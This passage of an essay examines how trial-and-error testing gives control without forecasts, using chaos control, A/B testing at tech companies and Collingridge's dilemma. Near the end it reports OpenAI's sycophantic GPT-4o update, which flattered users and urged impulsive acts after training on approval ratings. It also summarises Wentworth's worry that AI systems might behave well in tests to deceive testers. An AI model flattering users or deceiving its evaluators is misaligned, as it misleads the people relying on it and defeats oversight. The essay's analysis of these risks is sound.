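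One of his examples shows how an agent can reach its goal without ever knowing which room it is in. The agent must take one action in the first room and a different action in the second, but the two rooms look identical. If it always responds to what it sees in the same way, it never reaches the goal. If it chooses its actions at random, it is certain to reach the goal eventually.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any real agent could meet the theorem's condition for goals of every length. It considers agents that choose actions from the current state and the goal alone, without randomness. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. This result does not contradict the theorem, which concerns goals up to a fixed length, but it undermines the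 idea that we could learn the probabilities as exactly as we like just by setting longer goals.

Their alternative is to examine one action in one state at a time. If the agent does well at goals that depend only on the probability of a particular result of that action, its choices reveal that probability, even if it performs badly elsewhere. For a probability of one half, an *n* of 50 and a failure rate of 4 per cent, their formula gives a maximum error of about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the original formula. The algorithm that certifies an agent takes the true probability as an input and compares it with the probability implied by the agent's choices. Lu and colleagues note that an agent can often succeed even if its model is completely wrong about things that don't matter for its task. For example, an agent that shops online may depend on a single step, such as logging in, and could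 be wrong about most of the website.

### The control of chaos

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a way to control a chaotic system with small adjustments, even though tiny differences in such a system grow so fast that long-range forecasts are impossible.

A simple chaotic system consists of a number *x* between 0 and 1 that becomes 4*x*(1 − *x*) at each step. Starting from 0.2, the values are 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and so on, and they never settle down. A small error in the starting value doubles at each step on average, so if we know that value to within one millionth, our forecast is useless after about twenty steps.

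However, if the value is exactly 0.75, the next value is also 0.75. The system never stays there by itself, because any deviation near 0.75 doubles and changes sign at every step. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke realised that a chaotic system keeps passing close to unstable states like this one, and to unstable cycles. A controller can therefore wait until the system comes near the desired state, then slightly change a setting so that the next step lands almost exactly on it.

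Suppose the controller can vary the multiplier between 3.9 and 4.1. When *x* is near 0.75, raising the multiplier by 0.1 adds about 0.019 to the next value, which is enough to cancel deviations of up to about 0.009. The system comes this close to 0.75 about once every seventy steps on average. From 0.755, it would move to 0.740 and then 0.770 if left alone. With a multiplier of 4.053, the next value is 0.7497 instead, and one more small correction brings it to within a millionth of 0.75.

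This requires forecasting the change only one step ahead and only near the target. The equation can be unknown, because a record of past values is enough to estimate where the unstable state is, how fast deviations from it grow, and what the setting does. The estimates can be rough. The ideal correction to the multiplier is about 10.7 times the deviation, but any correction between 5.3 and 16 times the deviation makes small deviations shrink. Later in 1990, William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano used the method on a physical object, a magnetic metal ribbon that swayed chaotically in a changing magnetic field.

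While the controller waits for the value to come close to 0.75, nobody can predict more than about twenty steps ahead when that will happen. After the controller catches it, the value stays at 0.75 for as long as the corrections continue, so anyone can predict it a thousand steps ahead.

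## How testing raises a metric when forecasts fail

Someone who controls a chaotic system can at least forecast it one step ahead. Engineers who change a website know much less about what their users will do next, and the companies that test the most have found that their staff forecast badly.

### How often ideas work

*Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reports that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved their metric, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. If teams tested only the ideas they doubted, these figures would make their judgement look worse than it is. Kohavi and colleagues accept that this happens to some extent, but note that Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still saw fewer than half succeed.

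Success is rarer in products that engineers have been improving for years. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) puts the success rate at 15 per cent for Bing, 10 per cent for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8 per cent for Airbnb's search. The figures for Microsoft and Bing come from papers by people who ran the experiments, but the Netflix figure comes from a line in a 2007 book saying that the company considers nine in ten of the things it tries to be wrong. Companies also count successes differently, and nobody knows the true rates, so Kohavi and his co-authors offer the figures only as rough estimates.

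A low success rate does not prove that anyone forecast badly. If an engineer tries ideas that she gives a one in ten chance, and one in ten works, her forecasts were right. Guessing contests test forecasting more directly. Microsoft's property site once compared six designs for its "Find a home" box, and 21 people guessed beforehand which would win. Three were right, about as many as random guessing would produce. In another contest, Kohavi's team described eight past A/B tests and asked whether one version had won, the other had won, or there was no significant difference. The team offered a polo shirt to anyone with six right answers. More than 200 people replied, and nobody won. They averaged 2.3 right answers, whereas random guessing would average 2.7. The team wanted to convince colleagues that results are hard to predict, so it may well have picked tests with surprising results, and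 the contest probably exaggerates how badly people forecast.

Poor forecasts lead companies to delay good ideas and spend money on bad ones. Bing's longer ad headlines spent six months in the backlog, which cost something like $50 million in revenue. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, Bing also spent more than $25 million over about two years on integrating its search with Facebook and Twitter, then gave up because its key metrics had not moved. Even with over 10,000 experiments a year, Bing makes a find like the headline change only once every few years.

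### Gym visits

Specialists in human behaviour have also struggled to predict what will work. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) tested more than fifty four-week programmes for getting members of a gym chain to exercise more. Of these, 45 per cent significantly increased weekly visits, by 9 to 27 per cent. The best one offered tiny rewards to members who came back after missing a workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

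The researchers also asked 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies to predict how much each programme would increase visits. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares their predictions with a forecast that no programme would increase visits. That forecast was wrong about nearly half of the programmes but still did at least as well as the practitioners, so they must often have been far off about the size of the effects.

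Neither result stopped the researchers from finding good programmes, because they tried all of them at once and measured what happened.

### Selection without forecasts

Suppose the feed engineer has 100 ideas and cannot tell which are any good. The true effects of her changes on the metric follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 per cent, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and +1 per cent. Each test also has a random error, because chance may put slightly keener users in one of the groups. These errors follow the same distribution. She releases every change with a positive measured effect and discards the rest. The calculation assumes that all effects and errors are independent and that the gains from released changes add up.

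A measured result is the true effect plus the error. The spread of this sum is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41 per cent, and half of the results are positive. The positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the spread, so a released change measures +1.13 per cent on average. The effect and the error have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. A released change therefore has an average true effect of 0.56 per cent. Since she releases half of her changes, the expected true gain per test is

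½ × ½ × √2 × √(2/π) = 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.28 per cent,

or 28 per cent over 100 tests. If the gains compounded instead of adding up, the total would be between 32 and 33 per cent.

Three in four of the changes she releases really help. If each idea is a point on a graph, with its true effect on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical axis, the points form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction from the centre. She releases the changes above a diagonal line through the centre, where effect and error add up to more than zero. These cover 180 degrees around the centre, and the true effect is positive in 135 of those degrees, or 75 per cent.

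If the feed engineer released all 100 changes without testing them, she would gain nothing on average. With perfect foresight, she would release only the changes that help and gain 40 per cent. Testing gets her about 70 per cent of that gain, although she knows nothing beforehand about any particular change.

The gain is also dependable. Over 100 tests it averages 28 per cent, with a spread of about 6.5 percentage points, so the chance that the metric ends up lower than it started is less than one in 100,000. But her next idea has only a 37.5 per cent chance of producing a real gain. Half the time she will discard it, and one time in eight she will release something harmful. On Shepherd's measure, her control is therefore slight over one test and almost complete over 100.

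Real gains are much smaller. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of thousands of experiments at Microsoft, mostly at Bing, that rarely found an effect over 0.3 per cent. It also reports that 250 tests of Airbnb's search over a year and a half raised the share of visitors who book by 6 per cent in total, and that the average success added 0.3 per cent. This fits the success rate of 8 per cent, since 20 successes in 250 tests, at 0.3 per cent each, add up to about 6 per cent.

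### Overstated gains

If the feed engineer adds up the measured gains of the 50 or so changes she releases, she will claim 56 per cent, twice the true figure. She has done nothing wrong in any single test. But a change with a favourable error is more likely to measure positive, so the changes she keeps have favourable errors on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It gets worse as the tests get noisier:

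| Spread of the test error | True gain over 100 tests | Claimed gain | Released changes that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 36% | 45% | 85% |
| 1% | 28% | 56% | 75% |
| 3% | 13% | 126% | 60% |

An engineer who judged her methods by the claimed gain would think that the noisiest tests were the best.

Bing avoids this problem by testing successful changes twice. Its relevance team of several hundred people has to raise one metric by 2 per cent every year, and the team's total is the sum of the gains from all the changes it releases. Once an idea has succeeded, perhaps after several revisions, the team tests the final version again and counts only the second result. The engineers kept the change partly because the error in the first result was favourable, but the error in the second is independent of that decision, so it averages zero. If the feed engineer repeated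 her 50 successful tests, the new results would add up to about 28 per cent. She could instead halve each measured gain without repeating the tests, but only if she knew that her effects and errors had the same spread.

Very small tests can exaggerate gains far more than this. In 2023 Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported that rounding the corners of square elements on a website raised the share of visitors who clicked by 55 per cent, in a test of 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues then tested rounded buttons on the website of SeaWorld's theme park in Orlando and on two Norwegian shopping sites, each time with about two million users or more. They measured gains of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, none of them statistically distinguishable from zero. These were not exact repeats, because the sites and buttons were different. If rounding the corners really raised clicks by 2 per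 cent, a test of 919 visits would have only about a 3 per cent chance of showing a significant gain, and any significant gain it showed would be about 28 times too large on average.

Before the Norwegian results were available, Kohavi's group asked people with experience of more than ten A/B tests to forecast the effect. The median of the 87 forecasts was 0.1 per cent, and the highest was 8.2 per cent. The three tests together gave an average effect of 0.21 per cent. The respondents had volunteered, so they may not be typical, but their forecasts were much better than the guesses in the polo-shirt contest. They probably knew that such changes usually have little effect, but this general knowledge does not help anyone identify the exceptions.

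### False positives

In the feed engineer's case, a false positive is a harmful change that appears to raise the metric in a test. Real companies also test many changes that have no effect. They usually release a change only if its gain is statistically significant. By the usual standard, a gain is significant if a change with no effect would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, in at most 5 per cent of tests. Half of these differences would be gains, so a change with no effect has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to succeed.

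It is tempting to conclude that a significant gain is almost certainly real, but this depends on how many ideas are any good. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work, and its tests are large enough to detect a working idea 80 per cent of the time. (This figure is called the power of the test, and 80 per cent is the industry standard.) The company will find 80 of the 100 good ideas. It will also find about 22 of the 900 useless ones, because 2.5 per cent of them pass by chance. So about 22 of its 102 successes, or 22 per cent, are false. Kohavi and colleagues did this calculation for the success rates they had collected:

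| Company | Ideas that work | False successes at 80% power | False successes at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

The estimates from real data are similar. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2021) analyses 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimates that 18 to 25 per cent of the results significant at the 5 per cent level were false positives. The main reason was that about 70 per cent of the changes had no effect, not that the tests were too small.

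A company's observed success rate can be close to the share of its ideas that really work, even when many of its successes are false. If 10 per cent of its tests succeed at 80 per cent power, about 9.7 per cent of its ideas really work. But more than two in ten of the successes are false, and the company misses nearly as many good ideas as it wrongly accepts. Kohavi and Chen (2024) offer several ways to estimate the true rate from the observed one. They also propose running some tests for longer, which reduces false positives and catches more good ideas but makes testing take slightly longer overall. According to Kohavi, Airbnb's search team did something similar. It accepted a gain only if a change with no effect would produce such a large difference less than 1 per cent of the time, and it repeated any test where this probability was between 1 and 10 per cent.

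The 2014 blog post *In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)* argues that false positives aren't worth this trouble for a web company. A useless drug may have terrible side effects, but a bigger sign-up button that attracts no one does little harm. The post also claims that few A/B tests have negative results, which was not true at Microsoft. Kohavi and Chen hold that false positives are expensive in many kinds of software. Kohavi's team at Microsoft said it discarded changes that made no difference because every release has a cost and new code may be less reliable. Engineers may also build on a change that they wrongly think worked.

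### Many small tests or a few large ones

The feed engineer can afford many mistakes if she cares only about the metric. Suppose she divides the same users among 200 ideas instead of 100. Each test has half as many users, so the spread of its error rises from 1 per cent to 1.41 per cent, and the share of released changes that help falls from 75 to 70 per cent. But her expected true gain rises from 28 to 46 per cent, because she now has twice as many chances to find something good. She knows less about each change and gets more out of all of them together. (She will also claim 138 per cent, so she should not trust her own totals.)

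This assumes that ideas cost nothing and that effects follow a normal distribution. If a few ideas have enormous effects, as the Bing headline did, the case for trying many ideas is stronger. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) cites research arguing that firms in this position should often run many small tests and release changes on much weaker evidence than usual. But firms for which a false discovery is costly may do better with a stricter standard of evidence.

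The best rule for releasing changes also depends on how good the ideas are on average. Suppose the feed engineer's effects average −1 per cent instead of zero, with the same spread as before. About 16 per cent of her ideas would help, which is close to the success rate at Bing. Releasing every change that measured positive would lower the metric by about 2 per cent over 100 tests, while releasing only those that measured above +1 per cent would raise it by about 2.5 per cent. The recruit with the manual could therefore make the metric worse by following a rule suited to ideas that are better on average.

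So people who cannot identify the best ideas may still contribute a lot by ruling out bad ones. The expected gain is 28 per cent when ideas average zero, about eleven times as much as under the best rule when they average −1 per cent. If engineers made random edits to the ranking code, almost all of them would break it, and no amount of testing would help much. The engineer also has some predictive knowledge that the calculation leaves out. She chose to adjust the weight of comments because she knew it could affect what users see.

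### Whether a test is itself a forecast

One can object that testing only moves the prediction from before the trial to after it. The engineer releases a change expecting the gain to carry over to everyone and to last, so the test result serves as a forecast. Choosing the metric involves another forecast, about the company's long-term goals.

The engineer still has to make a forecast after the test, but a much easier one. She only has to expect that people will keep reacting as they just did, whereas before the test she would have had to work out how they would react to something they had never seen. She doesn't need to understand why they react that way. She also doesn't need to forecast the metric itself, because the effect of a change can stay nearly constant even when the metric is hard to predict. In one of Microsoft's tests, the new version of a page got 1.93 per cent more clicks per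 view than the old version in the first week, and 2.09 per cent more in the second. But when Kohavi and colleagues compared the new version's second week with the old version's first week, the difference was 11.38 per cent, because of influences unrelated to the change.

The engineer could make the remaining forecast even easier by leaving a few per cent of users on the old ranking after the release. She could then keep comparing the two groups and go back to the old ranking if the new one's advantage disappeared. Each week she would be relying only on the advantage lasting until the next comparison. This resembles controlling a chaotic system by looking one step ahead, but it would not work for damage that takes years to become visible or that she cannot undo.

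The procedure works only if test results usually hold up afterward. Sometimes they don't, for instance when users tire of a novelty. But nobody has to believe that they will, and the recruit has never thought about it. A critic could answer that whoever wrote the manual did think about it when deciding how long tests should last, which metric to use and how large a gain to require. On this view, the manual's writer made the prediction for her.

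That is probably true of most manuals, but a manual need not come about that way. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* recommends comparing possible rules for releasing changes by applying them to a company's past experiments. The company could then pick a rule without any view about why it beats the others, just as the engineer picks her changes. The rule's success would still depend on future experiments being like the past ones. Someone who thinks control requires knowledge of the means would want somebody at the company to know that they will be alike, while someone who thinks control is reliable success would only require that they are.

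## When trial and error still needs foresight

The feed engineer gained 28 per cent because the calculation treated each test result as a real, lasting effect on something she wants, plus random error. When that is false, she can follow the manual perfectly and make the app worse. Trial and error gives her control over what she wants only under four conditions:

- Her metric stands for what she wants.
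- The effect she measures lasts.
- A test on a small group resembles a launch to everybody.
- She can see her errors, survive them and undo them.

Companies have run into trouble with all four.

### The metric has to stand for the goal

A bug in a Bing experiment gave some users very poor search results. These users made over 10 per cent more searches each, and Bing earned over 30 per cent more from each of them. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that people searched again when they didn't find what they wanted, and clicked on more ads because the ads looked better beside bad results. Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search were among the executives' main long-term goals. Anyone who judged the experiment by those two measures would have chosen the worse search results.

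To find a better metric, Kohavi and his co-authors split the number of searches into three factors:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session.

The number of users can't show whether a change worked, because the engineers decide how large each test group is. A rise in searches per session may mean that people can't find what they want, and a fall may mean that they have given up. (A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity.) Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend raising sessions per user, since satisfied people come back more often.

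Suppose someone starts ten Bing sessions a month and makes two searches in each, or 20 in total. Bad results then raise her average to 2.4 searches per session, and she soon cuts back slightly, to 9.5 sessions a month. She now makes 22.8 searches a month, 14 per cent more than before, although she likes Bing less. Her total falls below 20 only when she is down to eight sessions, and by then the test is probably over.

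Kohavi's team could reject the bug without predicting what it would do, but they had to know that people want to finish searching quickly. A recruit instructed to maximize searches per user would have released the bug to everyone, and more tests on the same metric would not have revealed the mistake.

The feed engineer's metric, the number of days on which people open the app, is close to sessions per user. It probably measures satisfaction better for a search engine than for a social network. A dissatisfied searcher can switch to a rival in seconds, whereas someone whose friends all use one app may keep opening it on days when she would rather not. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes a case in which this metric conflicted with another goal. In early 2021 Facebook asked users which posts were good or bad for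 the world, and trained a model to recognise the bad ones so that it could show them to fewer people. The model worked, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook released a weaker version. The feed engineer would have discarded the first model after a single test because it lowered the metric.

OpenAI had trouble with a metric that stood in for users' approval. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

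OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. In the reinforcement learning part of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The feed engineer's calculation assumed that gains from separate changes add up, but here they seem not to have.

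OpenAI also tested the combined update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a small A/B test users seemed to like the new model. But the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model on those ratings. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, the flattery would make it worse but raise its score on such a test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new version, said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

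The testers vaguely predicted side effects, and they were right. But the public mostly hears about testers' doubts when they turn out to be justified, so this case doesn't show that companies should generally trust such feelings over tests. A company that had measured sycophancy would not have needed to decide how far to trust the testers' feelings, but it would have had to foresee that sycophancy was worth measuring.

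### The effect has to last

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Short tests are generally poor at detecting such changes. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways an effect can change as people get used to something. They may be keen to use a new feature at first and then lose interest (novelty), or use it more as they become familiar with it (primacy). The feed engineer will therefore release some changes that soon stop working and discard others that would have worked after a month or two.

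Google earns money when people click on ads in its search results, so showing more ads tends to look good in a short test. But people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines the long-term effect of a change as the effect that remains once the product has fully launched and users have changed their behaviour in response. This is hard to measure because the effect of what people learn over several weeks is often much smaller than that of the change itself, so a shift in the season or another part of the system can easily hide it.

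In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two ways to isolate what people learn from seeing extra ads. One is to show extra ads to a fixed group for several months, then go back to showing that group the same page as a comparison group. If the first group still clicks less often, the difference must come from what its members have learned. The disadvantage is that nobody knows the result until the end. The other method gives results during the experiment. Every day, the engineers draw a new random sample from a large pool of people who normally see the standard page, and show them the extra ads for that day only. They then compare this sample with the group that has seen the extra ads all along. Because both groups see the same page that day, a difference in how often they click shows the effect of the longer exposure.

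For ten changes to the ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 5 per cent at once, but people's willingness to click will eventually fall by 8 per cent, and a share 1 − e^(−*t*/60) of that fall has happened after *t* days. (These numbers are invented, and only the shape of the curve comes from Google.)

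| Day | Share of the fall so far | Clicks compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +5.0% |
| 14 | 21% | +3.3% |
| 54 | 59% | 0% |
| 90 | 78% | −1.5% |
| Eventually | 100% | −3.4% |

After two weeks the extra ads still look like a clear success, though they will lose clicks from about the eighth week onwards.

Google's studies usually lasted about three months. Their results led the company to cut the number of ads on its smartphone pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. But Google couldn't run a three-month study of every change, so it used the completed studies to build models that predict people's long-term reactions from the quality of the ads they see. It then judged later experiments by these predictions. The models covered a fairly large class of changes to the ads system, but the researchers found changes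 to the look of the page much harder to understand.

Google needed to forecast the effects of individual changes because it couldn't wait to measure the most important ones. It used earlier trials to learn how to make these forecasts from a short test of each change. Without forecasts, its engineers would have had to choose between showing too many ads and running far fewer experiments.

Three months may not be long enough either. Pandora, a music streaming service, assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months, with more than twice as many ads at the highest level as at the lowest. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* found that listeners were about three times as sensitive to ads in the long run as a month-long experiment would have shown (the month-long comparison comes from a 2019 seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics).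 *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that in another Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, the effect on how much people listened took more than a year to settle, but the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months. So even one company making one kind of change can't use a single standard length for its tests.

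Facebook once tested how sending fewer notifications affects the number of visits, which is the outcome the feed engineer cares about. It sent one group of users only a few notifications, choosing the most relevant. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog entry that quotes the company's analysts, reports that visits fell at first, then slowly recovered, and after a year were higher than they would have been with more notifications. The feed engineer would have discarded this change after a two-week test. The analysts kept the experiment running because they had a hunch that more satisfied people would end up using Facebook more, which was a forecast of the change's effect. A team with no hunches could have extended a random selection of its tests, but it would have spent years on many changes for which visits were never going to recover.

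A company can also check all its changes together. Platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests, and *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that they also keep a holdout group of users who get none of the changes. After a year, the difference between these users and everyone else shows the cumulative effect of what the company has released. This could show the feed engineer that her measured gains of 56 per cent were really 28 per cent, or that they had faded to nothing. If they had faded, the comparison wouldn't tell her which of her 50 changes was responsible. She could undo all of them, or form a theory about which ones people were likely to have tired of.

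Long experiments can also show that a plausible worry was unfounded or exaggerated. Facebook kept ads out of the news feeds of a random set of users for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared how much users with and without ads valued Facebook, using an experiment in which people took the prospect of deactivating their accounts seriously. It found no significant difference among 53,083 users. Someone generalising from ads blindness at Google might well have predicted that years of ads would make people value Facebook less.

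### A small test has to resemble the launch

An A/B test assumes that the version one user gets does not affect how other users behave. This is false by design on a social network, because most of what people see there comes from other people. Users in a holdout group, for example, still see posts from friends outside it.

In one experiment in the United States, Facebook let some users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that this led directly to 60,000 extra votes, and to another 280,000 through the users' friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

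Effects on friends can also mislead an engineer about the direction of a change. Suppose a new ranking makes someone open the app on *a* per cent more days if she has it herself, and on another *b* × *s* per cent more if a share *s* of her friends have it. In a test with randomly chosen users, *s* is on average the same in both groups, so comparing them measures only *a*. If the engineer then gives the ranking to everyone, *s* is 1 and the true effect is *a* + *b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the launch raises the metric four times as much as the test suggested. With *a* = 2 and *b* = −3, the test shows a 2 per cent gain, but the launch lowers the metric by 1 per cent. This could happen if the new ranking gives a user's posts more attention at the expense of everyone else's. The few who have it in the test benefit, but once everybody has it, nobody stands out and the competition puts some people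 off.

An engineer can reduce this problem by giving the same version to whole groups of people who mostly interact with one another, such as towns or circles of friends. Most of a user's friends then have the same version as the user, so the comparison includes most of *b*. The result is less precise, because the engineer is randomly assigning a few hundred towns instead of millions of people. She also has to realise, before setting up the test, that users affect one another, though she doesn't need to predict how.

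Facebook's 2018 ranking change is harder to classify. The company introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions" to show people more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands. Narayanan reconstructed the formula from Facebook's public descriptions and documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen. For each post, a machine-learning model predicts how likely a user is to like it, comment on it, reshare it and so on. Facebook multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers set by hand, adds up the results, and adjusts the total for how close the user is to whoever posted. A reshare had 30 times the weight of a like.

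Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking her cousin's holiday photo and a 0.2 per cent chance of resharing it. Counting only these two reactions, with a weight of 1 for a like and 30 for a reshare, the photo scores 0.20 + 30 × 0.002 = 0.26. An angry political post that she has a 5 per cent chance of liking and a 1 per cent chance of resharing scores 0.05 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.35, so it ranks above the photo unless the adjustment for closeness puts the cousin first. With a reshare weight of 1.5, the photo would score about 0.20 and the political post about 0.07.

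In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content. Posts that provoked outrage and division were reaching more people, so the change had done the opposite of what the company wanted. In 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. Comments kept a much higher weight, and Narayanan thinks the correction may have backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments.

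A small test would probably have missed part of this. If only 1 per cent of its readers have a new ranking, a publisher won't change what it writes, but it may do so when the ranking determines how many people see its work. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer who said that his team deliberately posted divisive content to get comments. But the change would have been poor even without such responses. Predicted reshares are a bad measure of meaningful contact with friends, and that would be true in a test of any size.

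Testing a weak version of a change can mislead as much as testing it on a small group. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and reduced the chance that users would see it. A 10 per cent reduction made almost no difference to how many people the post reached, but a 20 per cent reduction cut its reach tenfold. The exact numbers depend on the simulated network, but an engineer who extrapolated from the smaller reduction would have badly underestimated the effect of the larger one.

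Comparisons between users miss some effects. If a new ranking makes a country's politics nastier, people who don't have that ranking are affected too, because they live in the same country. Narayanan thinks that no test on individual users can measure this kind of harm, even in principle. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend studying units larger than the individual user and using observational data and simulations, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. These methods rely more on theories of how the effects arise, which the feed engineer has not needed so far.

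### Errors have to be visible, bearable and reversible

Fred could try every code for his reactor because a wrong one did nothing. In most trial and error, a wrong attempt has consequences, so it matters whether people notice the mistake, how much damage it does, and whether they can undo it.

OpenAI noticed and reversed its faulty GPT-4o update fairly quickly. It completed the release on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. One can see the release as a larger test that caught a problem the smaller one had missed. The recovery depended on the old version still being available and the flattery being easy to spot, and it did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

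Undoing a change doesn't always undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, give it up for a week. They would speak the language about as well as before, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, if a ranking has led people to distrust their neighbours, going back to the old ranking may not restore the trust.

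It is also not enough for a procedure to do well on average. Suppose one change in 1,000 would destroy the company. Over 100 tests, the chance of trying such a change is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. Over 1,000 tests it is about 63 per cent. Repetition made Fred certain to succeed, but here it makes disaster likely, and the company can't identify such changes from past tests because it has survived all of them. Someone has to recognise in advance which changes could do this kind of damage, and either avoid testing them or test them somewhere the damage can't spread.

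### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but often don't know enough about its social effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is expensive and slow. One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Whole cities now depend on cars, but nobody then could have made a convincing case for acting against the problems we now associate with them.

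Collingridge recommended choosing options whose mistakes are easy to discover and cheap to correct, rather than relying on better forecasting. He thought forecasts of social effects were too unreliable to justify costly decisions. For example, a country that builds several small power stations will learn from the first before it finishes the last. If it builds one enormous station, it may not discover a design mistake for ten years, and by then it has little choice but to keep the station.

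Companies that run A/B tests follow much of this advice when they release changes in stages and keep the old version. But following it also takes foresight, since somebody has to judge which decisions will be hard to reverse. That is usually easier than predicting what will go wrong. People can often tell beforehand how long something will take to build, how many people will rely on it, and whether the old version will still work. In 2018 Facebook could have expected publishers to adapt to the new ranking, even if it had no idea that the change would favour outrage.

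The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds. Google halved the number of ads on its smartphone pages long after introducing them, and Facebook changed the weight of a reshare after two years. But these companies could change their own systems, whereas Collingridge was mainly concerned with societies trying to control technologies that many independent people and firms depend on. Keeping decisions reversible is also expensive, and a company that always does so may lose to competitors that don't.

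### When there may be no second try

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people build something, see what goes wrong, and fix it. He thinks we will probably be fine if this also works for advanced AI. He concludes that AI would cause a catastrophe mostly in futures where this process fails, so people who want to prevent one should concentrate on those futures.

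Wentworth discusses several ways trial and error could fail. AI systems might become much more capable so suddenly that the first mistake leaves no chance to try again. A system might behave well during tests to deceive its testers. Or the problem might be one that nobody thinks to look for. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works, and he shares the plans online without having asked whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb. Wentworth also thinks that training AI on human approval makes matters worse, because it rewards systems for hiding problems from the people who judge them. The GPT-4o update is a mild example of how this can happen without an intention to deceive.

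One objection is that the argument only tells people where to direct their effort, and does so by assuming that the success of trial and error is fixed in each possible future. But that success depends partly on what people do, such as keeping dangerous systems isolated, measuring more of what matters, and giving themselves time to react. So working on ordinary testing could prevent the failures that worry Wentworth.

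In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had already answered a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He accepts that people may have to get AI right on the first attempt that matters, but he expects them to learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. This seems right. Pilots, for example, practise in simulators for emergencies in which they will get only one chance. But earlier failures help only if they resemble the later ones, and nobody can establish that by trial and error before the attempt that matters.

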